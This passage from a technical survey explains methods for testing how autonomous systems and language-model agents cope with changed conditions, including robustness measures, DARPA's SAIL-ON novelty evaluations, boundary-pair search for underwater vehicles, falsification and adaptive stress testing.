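### Measuring the loss

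To measure any of this, the tester needs performance as a function of the scenario. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, write the probability of a failure $F$, given that a run starts in state $s$, as

$$f^*(s) = P(F \mid S = s)$$

so a simple performance score is the probability of success, $J(s) = 1 - f^*(s)$. It has to be a probability because the same scenario can end in different ways. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran one simulated survey mission three times with realistic drift in the vehicle's navigation. One run met both the mission goals and the safety goals, one met only the safety goals, and one met only the mission goals.

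Three measures are common. With a baseline $s_0$ and changed scenarios $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from a range $R$, they are

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(s_0) - J(s_i)\right]$$

$$\text{worst case} = \min_{s \in R} J(s)$$

$$\text{loss per unit of change} = \frac{J(s) - J(s')}{\delta(s, s')}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change between two scenarios $s$ and $s'$. Testers usually want the largest value of the last one.

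Here are invented success rates for two delivery robots as a tester dims the street lamps.

| Dimming | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 85% | 95% |
| 30% | 80% | 95% |
| 40% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| **Average drop** | **15 points** | **15 points** |
| **Worst case** | **70%** | **20%** |
| **Largest loss per point of dimming** | **0.5** | **7.5** |

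The average drop is the same for both, but Robot B is brittle somewhere between 40% and 50%. Its true loss per unit could be far higher than 7.5, since the whole collapse might happen within a single point of dimming. (Finding such a performance boundary takes a search of its own.)

All three numbers depend on the tester's choices. If the tests had stopped at 40% dimming, Robot B's average drop would have been 0, against 12.5 for Robot A. The average also depends on how often each condition comes up. If the five milder conditions are equally common, Robot B succeeds more often overall whenever 50% dimming makes up less than a sixth of its routes. An operator who can keep the robots indoors on dark nights might reasonably prefer Robot B. To compare loss per unit between dimming and obstacle movement, the tester must first decide how many metres of movement are equivalent to one point of dimming.

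Luck can also easily distort the worst case. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in each of 50 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario ten times. There is a 47% chance that at least one scenario will score 60% or lower, even though none is harder than the others. Before reporting a worst case, the tester should run that scenario again and use only the new results.

### Cases that strain the definitions

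A robot that always stands still makes the same decision whatever the tester changes, so its average drop in score and its loss per unit are both zero. It does not meet the definition of robustness, because standing still was not an acceptable decision in the baseline scenario, but it would rank first in a table that lists only drops. The tester therefore has to report the baseline score next to the drop. *NovGrid* (2022), which presents a simple grid world for testing learning agents, also measures the drop relative to the score of an agent that acts at random.

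An abrupt change of decision isn't enough to show brittleness, which concerns lost performance. For example, an underwater vehicle that needs 30% of its charge to get home safely is right to continue its survey at 31% and turn back at 29%. But if the score counts only completed surveys, it will fall from 1 to 0 between those two levels and make the vehicle look brittle even though it decided correctly.

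In a simulated example from Mullins and colleagues, an obstacle narrows a channel and the vehicle collides. When they shift the obstacle very slightly, the vehicle avoids it, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and heads for its recovery point. The vehicle doesn't reach the target in either run, but it makes a good decision in the second. Mullins and colleagues therefore score mission success and safety success separately.

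Another solution is partial credit. In a simulated military mission, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent 0 for failure, 1 for success and 0.5 for aborting after it has correctly detected a change and understood enough to justify stopping. This is better than treating an abort as a failure, but a fixed 0.5 is crude. Aborting deserves a 1 if the mission has become impossible, because it is then the best available decision, but it may deserve less than 0.5 if a competent agent could have finished.

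A system can also keep choosing the right action for the wrong reason. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) describes an agent for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent chooses each push by simulating what will happen next. Its performance was robust to changes in gravity and the length of the pole, even though its world model still used the old values. Larger errors in the pushing force did reduce its score. A tester who concluded from the first result that the agent understood the new physics would have overestimated its ability to handle other changes.

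Finally, a system may degrade slowly and without warning. Robot A never loses more than 5 points in a step, but at 50% dimming it fails six times as often as at baseline. If it reports nothing unusual, its operators will keep sending it out. Robot B could be safer if it fails by stopping and calling for help. None of the three measures captures warnings, so the tester has to record separately how often a warning came before a failure, how early it came, and how often the system raised a false alarm.

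### Adapting, learning and handing over

People use "adaptability" for at least three things that need different tests.

Within a single task, a system can adapt by making a new plan with the software and knowledge it already has. For example, when the delivery robot finds a gate locked, it goes round by the car park. To test this kind of adaptation, the tester resets the robot after each run so that it can't use what it learned about the gate in earlier runs.

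When a system learns after deployment, what it stores changes, so later runs depend on earlier ones. Resetting it between runs would erase the learning being tested. *NovGrid* reports an experiment in which an agent learned to open a door with one of two keys, and the researchers then changed which key worked. After one more attempt, the agent scored 0.22. It took around 300,000 further steps to level off at 0.8, which was lower than before the change, so whether it counts as adaptable depends on how long its user can wait.

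*NovPhy* (2023) compared how learning methods handled changes to a version of the game Angry Birds. One change strengthened an upward air current, which ruined the players' aim. A neural network that had learned the normal game and could not update itself passed 7% of the changed levels late in the series. The same kind of network passed 13% when it kept training, and 56% with an added component designed to cope with changes. Human volunteers, none of them experienced players, passed 78%. The experimenters told all three networks when the change occurred, so their scores measure how well they adapted to the change but not whether they could detect it.

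A system can also learn through its developers. A driverless-car company collects data from its fleet, retrains the software and sends out a new version. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, don't count this as part of the ability they want to test, because the agent has to recognise the change and respond by itself, in real time. The fleet's improvement may matter more to a passenger, but it doesn't help the first car that encounters the change.

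A system can also hand control to a human. This is often the right response, but the result then reflects the person's skill as well as the machine's. A robot that calls its operator at every puddle would finish nearly all its deliveries. The tester should therefore report deliveries the robot completed alone separately from those where it needed help, and check that the operator had enough time to take over.

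### Woods on brittleness

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, has a different account of brittleness, based largely on studies of how people and organisations deal with surprises, such as how an emergency department responds to a mass casualty event. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) starts from the premise that every system has finite resources and so can handle only a limited range of conditions. Brittleness is a rapid collapse of performance when events push the system beyond that range. Its opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the range by finding new resources, responses and priorities. For example, an emergency department might call in off-duty staff and postpone routine care.

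Woods holds that the quantity to measure is the risk of saturation, meaning the risk that the system uses up its remaining capacity to respond. In a hypothetical fleet of delivery robots, two remote operators can each help three robots at once. On a normal day two robots need help at any time, and in fog six do. Every parcel arrives on both days, so the average drop in success rate is zero. Yet the operators have gone from using a third of their capacity to using all of it, and a seventh robot that needs help will have to wait. Woods would call the fleet brittle on the foggy day, before its performance has fallen.

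The earlier measures describe losses within a range that the tester chose, whereas Woods is concerned with events outside any range that the designers planned for. His earlier article, *Four Concepts for Resilience* (2015), therefore lists robustness and graceful extensibility as separate meanings of "resilience". His definition also does not depend on the size of the change, because a small event can cause a collapse if the system is already near its limit. The system he has in mind usually includes people, so a robot that stops abruptly in fog may be brittle on its own but still belong to a fleet that copes well, provided the operators have spare capacity.

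Operating records can therefore make a system look more robust than it is. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than those responsible for them realise, because staff anticipate trouble and quietly fill the gaps. For example, if a shopkeeper moves the bins out of a delivery robot's way each morning, the robot's record will be excellent, but only while the shopkeeper is there to move them.

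Woods's account is harder to turn into a test. A tester can count operators and fuel, but a neural network has no obvious gauge of its unused capacity to handle surprises. His main evidence is case studies, which show how collapses developed but don't provide a score for comparing two robots. A tester can still apply his idea by placing several demands on the system at once and recording whether it succeeds and how much time, fuel or human attention is left.

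### Changing the world without notice

The most systematic attempt to measure how well agents adapt to unforeseen change was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues report that ten teams designed agents and six evaluated them, in settings that included Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole and image recognition. The programme used "novelty" to mean a change that violates the assumptions of an agent or its designers.

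In Kejriwal and Thomas's Monopoly test, an agent plays a series of games against three opponents that don't adapt. In a series of 40, the first nine games might use the normal rules and the rest include a novelty, such as extra dice or a biased die. The starting point of the novelty varies between series, and the agent's developers don't know it in advance. Because dice make the results noisy, the evaluators repeat the series several times for each novelty.

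They then score three things separately.

In detection tests, the agent must raise an alarm when it infers that the world has changed. A series of games counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. Evaluators also record the share of series with a false alarm and the number of games before a correct alarm.

*The immediate drop.* This uses the first 10% of games after the change. If $P_{\alpha}$ is the performance of the agent and $P_{\beta}$ that of a standard agent with no means of handling novelty, the score is

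$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}$$

*Recovery.* This uses the last 10% of games and compares the two agents after the change:

$$\text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

If the standard agent won 60% of its games before the change and the tested agent wins 45% just after it, the first score is 0.75. If by the end the tested agent wins 60% and the standard agent 30%, the second score is 0.67. A second score of 0.5 would mean the two agents were equally good.

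A Monopoly agent from Tufts University and Arizona State University did very well on an early version of these measures. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent compared the state of the board with the state it had predicted from its rules, and revised the rules when the two differed. An outside team tested it on more than 60 novelties, grouped into three types with three levels of difficulty each, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent detected all the novelties in eight of the nine groups and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. It missed some because they had no effect until a player did something the agent rarely did, such as acquiring all the green properties.

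Thai and colleagues report performance relative to a standard agent that won 65% of its games. Converting their figures back into win rates gives 79% to 98% for their agent before the changes, depending on the group, and 74% to 99% after them. Its win rate fell in five of the nine groups, though never by more than 7 points, so their conclusion that it handled the novelties "perfectly" is too strong.

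A high score after the change doesn't show how much the agent adapted. In a separate test, Thai and colleagues switched off the part of an agent that detects and handles novelty.

| Type of novelty | Win rate with novelty handling | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

The agent without novelty handling still won most of its games. Adaptation added between 7 and 17 points, and the rest came from good Monopoly play that still worked after the changes.

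Holder and colleagues list among the lessons of the SAIL-ON programme that an agent's performance after a change doesn't directly depend on detecting it. Another SAIL-ON agent, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), won 76% of its games under normal rules. It detected only 32% of the hardest changes to how the game was represented, yet won 82% of games with them. It detected 48% of the hardest new kinds of object, but won just 29% of games with them. Detection is still worth measuring because a human supervisor may need the warning even when the agent performs well without detecting the change.

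### Breaking the assumption behind a success

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take a more targeted approach with software agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They start with a successful run and identify something the agent relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. They then remove it, in this case by making the folder read-only, without telling the agent or changing the instructions or marking. They keep the changed task only if the original solution now fails, a revised solution works, and the language model GPT-5.5 completes the task in at least one attempt.

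Seven language models attempted three sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. After the test environment was changed, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes (94.5% against 89.4%) but less often after them (61.9% against 74.2%).

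The third set also shows why a drop should be measured relative to its baseline. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, losing two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39% of its own. Mistral seems the more adaptable only if the drops are compared in percentage points, 14 against 29.

To find out where adaptation failed, Singh and colleagues reran the first set and told the models exactly what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Even without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of the original runs, according to step-by-step labels assigned by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs, and Grok in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often retried what had already failed, which resembles a pattern that Woods calls getting stuck in outdated approaches.

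The researchers selected changes that would break a working solution, so these drops do not estimate how often ordinary software updates cause an agent to fail. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, because the test includes only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved after the change.

### Whether a designed novelty is unforeseen

Somebody had to think of each of these changes and program it, so a sceptic can fairly ask in what sense they were unforeseen. Under SAIL-ON, a change counts as unforeseen if the agent and its designers do not foresee it, even if the tester does. Holder and colleagues describe a firewall between designers and testers, which the programme set up because designers had often evaluated their own agents. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports that one team's agent detected 73.8% of the novelties in its test. The evaluators kept the rest secret so that the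 team could not tailor its agent to them. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results.

The firewall dealt with only the crudest form of the problem, because the designers still knew a good deal about what was coming. Kejriwal and Thomas published an example generator and occasionally released novelties from past evaluations. They also relied on the teams' good faith not to exploit telltale signs in the software. Thai and colleagues' agent had separate modules for identifying particular types of novelty, and it faced only one novelty per tournament. Its results are good evidence that it could handle new examples of the kinds of change its designers expected, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a kind nobody expected.

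Generating changes automatically doesn't remove this limit. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to propose changes, so their tests cover only what GPT-5.5 could generate. They also found that training on such changes can help agents handle them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 11.1% of changed tasks after ordinary training and 29.5% when half its training tasks contained generated changes. On a second, harder set of tasks, the same training raised its score from 2.7% to 5.0%, so some of the skill carried over. But a developer who trains and tests an agent on changes from the same generator will overstate how well it copes with surprises.

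Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, so no test can include them. A tester can approximate them more closely by keeping a whole category of change secret, such as changes to how tools report errors, and comparing the agent's score on that category with its score on familiar ones. If it scores much lower on the secret category, the agent has probably learned to handle particular kinds of change rather than change in general.

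## Searching for the conditions at which a decision changes

Suppose a delivery robot drives on in one scenario and stops in another, where the only difference is slightly dimmer street lamps. If the runs are repeatable, the dimmer light made the robot stop. A performance boundary is a region of the scenario space where a small change in a factor produces a different kind of outcome. A boundary pair is two nearly identical scenarios on opposite sides of that boundary.

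In the narrow-channel example from Mullins and colleagues, a simulated underwater vehicle either hits an obstacle or avoids it and turns back. The two scenarios differ only in one coordinate of the obstacle, which is 0.80 in one and 0.79 in the other. An engineer can replay the two runs side by side and look for when they diverge.

A boundary pair shows which change altered the decision, but the decision may also depend on conditions that both scenarios share. If the ground was wet in both street scenarios, the robot might stop only when a street is both wet and dark. The tester would have to repeat the pair on dry ground to find out.

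### Bisection on one factor

When only one factor varies, the tester can find a boundary pair by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the robot drives on at 40% dimming and stops at 50%. The tester tries the midpoint, 45%, keeps the half where the robot drives on at one end and stops at the other, and repeats. The results below are invented.

| Run | Dimming | Decision | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
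| 1 | 45% | Stops | 40–45% |
| 2 | 42.5% | Drives on | 42.5–45% |
| 3 | 43.75% | Stops | 42.5–43.75% |
| 4 | 43.13% | Drives on | 43.13–43.75% |
| 5 | 43.44% | Drives on | 43.44–43.75% |
| 6 | 43.59% | Drives on | 43.59–43.75% |
| 7 | 43.67% | Drives on | 43.67–43.75% |

After $n$ runs the interval is $10/2^n$ points wide, so seven runs narrow it to 0.08 points. Testing every tenth of a point between 40% and 50% would take 99 runs.

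Bisection relies on the robot making the same decision each time it meets the same scenario. If each run has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven runs is wrong, and the method never rechecks a half it has discarded. Running each scenario three times and taking the majority cuts that risk to 5%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because decisions are usually least consistent close to the boundary. If the robot stops in about half of the runs at 43.6%, the tester should report a range instead of a single value.

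Bisection also assumes that the decision flips only once. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one factor at a time for agents built on language models and found that accuracy often rose and fell several times. GPT-5.2 performed almost perfectly when the test moved it to a new place every ten steps, but moves at intermediate frequencies could worsen its performance. If a decision flips twice within the interval, both ends give the same decision and bisection can't start. If it flips three times, bisection finds one flip without revealing the other two. Testing widely spaced points across the whole range first makes both problems less likely.

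The boundary is a curve when two factors vary, but with eighteen it is a surface with too many dimensions to draw. Bisection finds only the point where one line crosses that boundary.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to search many factors at once. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, explain that US military test ranges can conduct very few live runs of each vehicle. The tool treats the vehicle's decision software as a black box, runs it through a large number of simulations and recommends scenarios worth testing live.

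The fullest account is a doctoral dissertation by the tool's lead algorithm developer, Mullins (2018), *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*. The tester chooses the environmental factors and their ranges, and the tool rescales each range to run from 0 to 1. A scenario $s$ contains one value for each factor, and the simulator returns a list of scores $y(s)$, such as the fuel left and the number of waypoints reached. Mullins then defines three terms.

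- A *performance mode* $P$ is a category of scores that represents a distinct type of performance. Every possible list of scores belongs to exactly one mode.
- The *boundary region* between modes $P_a$ and $P_b$ contains every scenario in either mode that has a scenario in the other mode within a distance $D_\varepsilon$.
- A *boundary pair* is two tested scenarios, each the other's closest neighbour in a different mode, that satisfy

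$$y(s_i) \in P_a, \qquad y(s_j) \in P_b, \qquad |s_i - s_j| < D_\varepsilon$$

The underwater vehicle has four modes, because it can meet or miss its mission goals and meet or miss its safety goals. This makes six possible kinds of boundary between two modes.

The aim is to cover as much of the boundary regions as possible with a fixed number of runs. Mullins reasons that the tester learns little from a run if the vehicle was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. He also argues against testing only the worst conditions, since a decision can change in mild ones.

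To choose the next runs, the tool needs a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the results of runs not yet made. The 2017 version used Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth surface to past results and estimates how uncertain it is at each untested point. The tool favoured scenarios where the surface was steep and the uncertainty high. But the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. Mullins therefore developed a simpler model that looks up the $K$ past runs most similar to a candidate scenario and calculates

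$$I(s) = \sigma_K(s)^{g} \cdot d_K(s)^{v}$$

Here $\sigma_K$ is the variance of those runs' scores, $d_K$ is their average distance from the candidate, and $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two. When the scores are categories, the share of neighbour pairs that fall into different categories replaces the variance. The following invented example uses ten neighbours and $g = v = 1$.

| Candidate | Ten nearest past runs | Disagreement | Average distance | $I(s)$ |
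|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| B | 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| C | 10 successes | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The tool would run A first. B is probably near a boundary too, but it already has plenty of runs around it. C scores zero even though nobody has tested anything close to it, so the search could overlook a small pocket of failures in a region where every earlier run succeeded. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading some of their runs evenly over the scenario space.

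The whole search has four steps.

1. Run a batch of randomly chosen scenarios.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the results so far.
3. Generate many random candidates and calculate $I(s)$ for each.
4. Run the candidates with the highest values, then go back to step 2 until no runs are left.

The tool then sorts the results into performance modes. If the scores are yes or no, each combination of scores is a mode. If they are continuous, mean-shift clustering puts similar scores into the same mode, without a preset number of groups. A second clustering method, DBSCAN, splits each mode into connected regions of the scenario space, because a vehicle may fail in two unrelated sets of conditions. Finally, the tool matches each scenario with its nearest neighbour in a different mode, discards pairs that are too far apart, and ranks scenarios by their distance from a boundary.

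Mullins tested the search on artificial functions whose boundaries he knew. With two factors, the search covered 90% of the boundary in 500 runs, while a Sobol sequence, a formula that spreads points evenly, needed 1,100. With three factors, the search needed 12,100 runs and the Sobol sequence needed 26,200. The search took roughly half as many runs in both cases, but adding the third factor multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods.

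Irrelevant factors are easier to deal with. When Mullins added ten factors that had no effect, the share of runs near a boundary fell by about 90%, which left the search no better than spreading the runs evenly. He then used a classification tree to estimate how much each factor mattered and gave the unimportant ones less weight in the distance calculation. With this change, the share fell by only about 15%.

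### How close the pairs are with eighteen factors

For a more realistic test, Mullins simulated an underwater survey with 18 factors, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the period in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. He collected about 850,000 valid runs by spreading the tests evenly and 883,000 by using the guided search. The guided search found more of the rare outcomes, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together.

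The two scenarios in a pair could also differ considerably. A distance of 0.01 in this space could mean starting 27 minutes later or moving a small obstacle by 457 metres. Even scenarios that are each other's nearest neighbours among hundreds of thousands can differ in many ways, so the engineer has to work out which difference changed the decision.

Mullins, for example, compares two scenarios. In one, the vehicle failed its mission but got home safely. In the other, it completed the mission but crossed a forbidden area on the way back. He ruled out the small obstacles as the cause because the vehicle never came near them, and the start time because it was the same in both, which left the transmission period. A shorter period made the vehicle set off to transmit earlier, before it had wasted much fuel trying to get round a barrier, so it had enough left to finish the survey. It then got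 stuck behind the barriers and the forbidden area and, following its safety rules, went straight through the forbidden area to reach home before its fuel ran out.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from two runs. A tester could check it by copying only the transmission period from one scenario into the other and seeing whether the outcome flips.

### When the same scenario ends differently

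These first simulations gave the same result every time. To study what happens when results vary between runs of the same scenario, Mullins added random currents and drift in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. He generated 40,000 scenarios by varying five factors (the start time and the coordinates of one obstacle and one no-go area) and ran each scenario ten times.

Outcomes changed across wide bands of conditions rather than at sharp boundaries. As the no-go area moved closer to the route, the vehicle entered it more often, but only because it drifted slightly to one side while following the same plan in every run. In another scenario, about half the runs ended safely and half in a collision on the way home. There the plan did change between runs, because small differences in the current affected whether the vehicle estimated that it had enough fuel to go on.

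Mission success or failure varied less in the second scenario, where the plan changed, than in some others where the plan stayed the same. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area, a continuous measure, varied sharply just where the plan changed. A search that uses only pass or fail can therefore devote most of its runs to near misses and overlook a real change of decision.

Mullins's remedy was to break each pass-or-fail score down into the measurements behind it and look for boundaries in those as well. As Mullins and colleagues increased the position drift, boundaries based on pass or fail became so blurred that a classifier could separate the two sides no better than chance. Boundaries based on distances to the waypoint and recovery point stayed clear. However, the extra measurements can't all guide the search, because each one adds boundaries to cover and leaves fewer runs for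 the rest.

Mullins returned to an artificial function with two factors and widened its boundaries to find out how much noise the search could tolerate. The search's advantage over an even spread shrank steadily and disappeared when the standard deviation of the boundary's width reached 0.35, about a third of each factor's range. At that width, the outcomes overlapped almost everywhere, so the surrogate model had no pattern to learn. Random errors scattered over the whole space were harder for the search than blurred boundaries, because each stray result looks like a boundary. The search's performance dropped steeply as the error rate rose to 10%, though it still did better than the even spread.

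### The 2017 trial in the water

In November 2017 the team tested the tool's predictions on a real vehicle, an Iver2 about a metre and a half long, at a US Navy test range at Keyport. The vehicle ran the laboratory's own decision software as a stand-in for a military system.

The team varied 13 factors and generated 150,000 scenarios. It spread 30,000 of them evenly and used the guided search to choose the rest. About 120,000 ran successfully. The test range allowed only 24 runs in the water, so the team picked five boundary pairs, planned to run each of the ten scenarios in them twice, and kept four runs in reserve.

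Before the trial, they generated another 2,000 simulated scenarios around each chosen one. Most of the chosen scenarios were much closer to a boundary than estimated from the original data. In the third pair, for example, the estimated distance fell from 0.247 to 0.050 for one scenario and 0.042 for the other. The extra runs also revealed boundaries that the first search had missed. In that pair, a very small change in the length of the transmission period could make the vehicle complete one, two or three survey areas. The team expected trouble with the third and fourth pairs and prepared spare versions with the two scenarios further apart.

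The tidal data supplied for the simulation had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's real speed also differed from its simulated speed. Together, these differences shifted all the boundaries in a similar way.

| Pair | Decision tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to keep heading for a waypoint too close to a no-go area | Matched the simulation |
| 2 | Whether to give up a waypoint near a no-go area | Decision matched, but the rest of the route differed |
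| 3 | When to leave the survey to transmit data | Both scenarios fell on the same side until the team changed the transmission periods |
| 4 | Whether to resume the survey after transmitting | Both scenarios fell on the same side until the team lowered one starting battery level |
| 5 | Whether to transmit before surveying | Matched, but bad weather allowed only one run |

Even after the adjustment, the vehicle in the fourth pair turned back earlier than predicted. Mullins concludes that the trial validated the simulation because the vehicle showed every behaviour the team had targeted. The results support the narrower conclusion that the simulation was good at predicting which decisions would change but less reliable at predicting where they would change. For two of the five pairs, the error was large enough to hide the change. The follow-up sampling was valuable because it identified those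 two pairs in advance.

The trial was also easier than a fully realistic one. The team had no practical way to put large obstacles in the water, and the vehicle had no sonar to detect them. Instead, the software treated no-go areas on a map as obstacles and detected them with a simulated sonar while the vehicle moved through real currents.

### Falsification: looking for any violation

A tester who only wants to know whether a system can break a rule has no need to map its boundaries. Falsification means searching for a single run that violates a stated requirement. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, explain that most current methods turn this into a minimisation problem. They give each run a robustness value $\rho$, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement. (This is a narrower use of "robustness"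 than the ability to keep making good decisions.) If the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from pedestrians, and $d(t)$ is its distance from the nearest one at time $t$, then

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 0.5$$

A negative $\rho$ is a violation. The search runs a scenario, calculates $\rho$, picks another scenario that is likely to score lower, and stops at the first negative value. If the closest distances in three successive runs are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 metres, $\rho$ falls from 0.9 to 0.4 to 0.1, and the search is probably approaching a violation.

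Some programs choose the next scenario with a surrogate model that predicts $\rho$. Others search without a model, for example by mutating and recombining the scenarios that came closest to failure. Elimelech and colleagues point out that surrogate models usually assume $\rho$ changes smoothly, which may not hold when a requirement has several parts. Somebody also has to define $\rho$, which is much easier for a requirement like "keep your distance" than for one like "deliver the parcel sensibly".

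Their own method, meta-planning, treats the search as a route-finding problem. Each point on the route is an environment together with the path the system takes through it. Each move makes a small change to the environment, such as shifting an obstacle, and then updates the system's path. To save time, the program simulates only the part of the path that needs updating. It builds a tree of these changes until it reaches an environment where the system fails. In tests on a simulated car steered by a neural network, the method did better than the alternatives they tried.

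Elimelech and colleagues care more about the final failure than the route to it. For someone studying decisions, the last step of that route could be just as useful, because only a local change separates an environment where the system met the requirement from one where it did not. If that change is small enough, the two environments form a boundary pair.

### Adaptive stress testing: looking for the most likely failure

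A real failure may not be worth fixing. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driver could avoid. A falsification program could stop after finding that crash, whereas Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure.

Their method changes the environment throughout a run. At each time step $t$ it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The tester supplies a probability model $p(x_t \mid z_t)$ of how likely each disturbance is when the simulation is in state $z_t$. The objective is

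$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \; \prod_t p(x_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

For example, suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision in two ways, each five steps long. The first consists of four ordinary movements with probability 0.5 each and a sudden leap with probability 0.0001, for a combined probability of about 0.000006. The second consists of five slightly unusual movements with probability 0.2 each, for a combined probability of 0.00032. The second is about 50 times as likely, so the method should return it.

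A learning program searches for this sequence by trial and error, much as another program might learn to play a game. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the cycle. The program picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it and lets the system under test respond, and the simulator then reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure occurred. The program's reward is

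$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid z_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure. Adding up logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the likeliest earns the most.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances. In each run, the search follows branches that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried, adds a new branch, and finishes with random disturbances. It then updates its estimate of how good each branch is. ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they couldn't restart it from the middle of a run. Instead,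 they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor and searched for the most likely run in which only the new system failed. This variant is useful after a software update because it leaves out situations that neither version could handle.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only ordinary ones and never find a failure. The distance term $d$ helps to prevent this, but a good measure of distance isn't always available. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, they replaced the usual learning methods with go-explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance. Without a distance term, it found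 failures in scenarios where other learning methods could not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had already reported that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found.

The answer still depends on the probability model. If the model's pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the search will rank failures in the wrong order. The most likely single failure may also account for only a small part of the danger. For example, 500 different failures with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each are together 50 times as likely as one failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

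### Starting from a model of another system

All these searches begin with little or no knowledge of the system under test, so they take a long time to find rare failures. Yang and colleagues start with a neural network already trained on tests of a similar system to predict failures. Its predictions will be partly wrong for the new system, so the method corrects them as results come in. It retrains the network when many runs are available, and only adjusts the weights in a mixture of existing models when there are few.

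If $p(s)$ is how often scenario $s$ occurs naturally, and $S_c$ is the set of scenarios where the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold, the method draws its tests from

$$q(s) = \epsilon\, p(s) + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{p(s)\,\mathbb{1}[s \in S_c]}{P(S_c)}$$

With probability $\epsilon$, the method runs an ordinary scenario; otherwise it keeps drawing ordinary scenarios until it gets one from the risky set. The runs that skip this filter protect against a bad surrogate model. Yang and colleagues note that these runs guarantee complete coverage of the failures, but this is true only with unlimited runs. A failure that the model doesn't predict takes, on average, $1/\epsilon$ times as many runs to find as it would in plain random testing.

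### Stress-testing language-model planners

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models that act as planners. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues froze a simulated motorway scene and changed how they described it to a model that had to choose a car's next move. They could leave out the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes of the cars, add noise to the numbers, shuffle the order of the details, remove the worked examples, or ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style. These options allow 240 descriptions of each scene.

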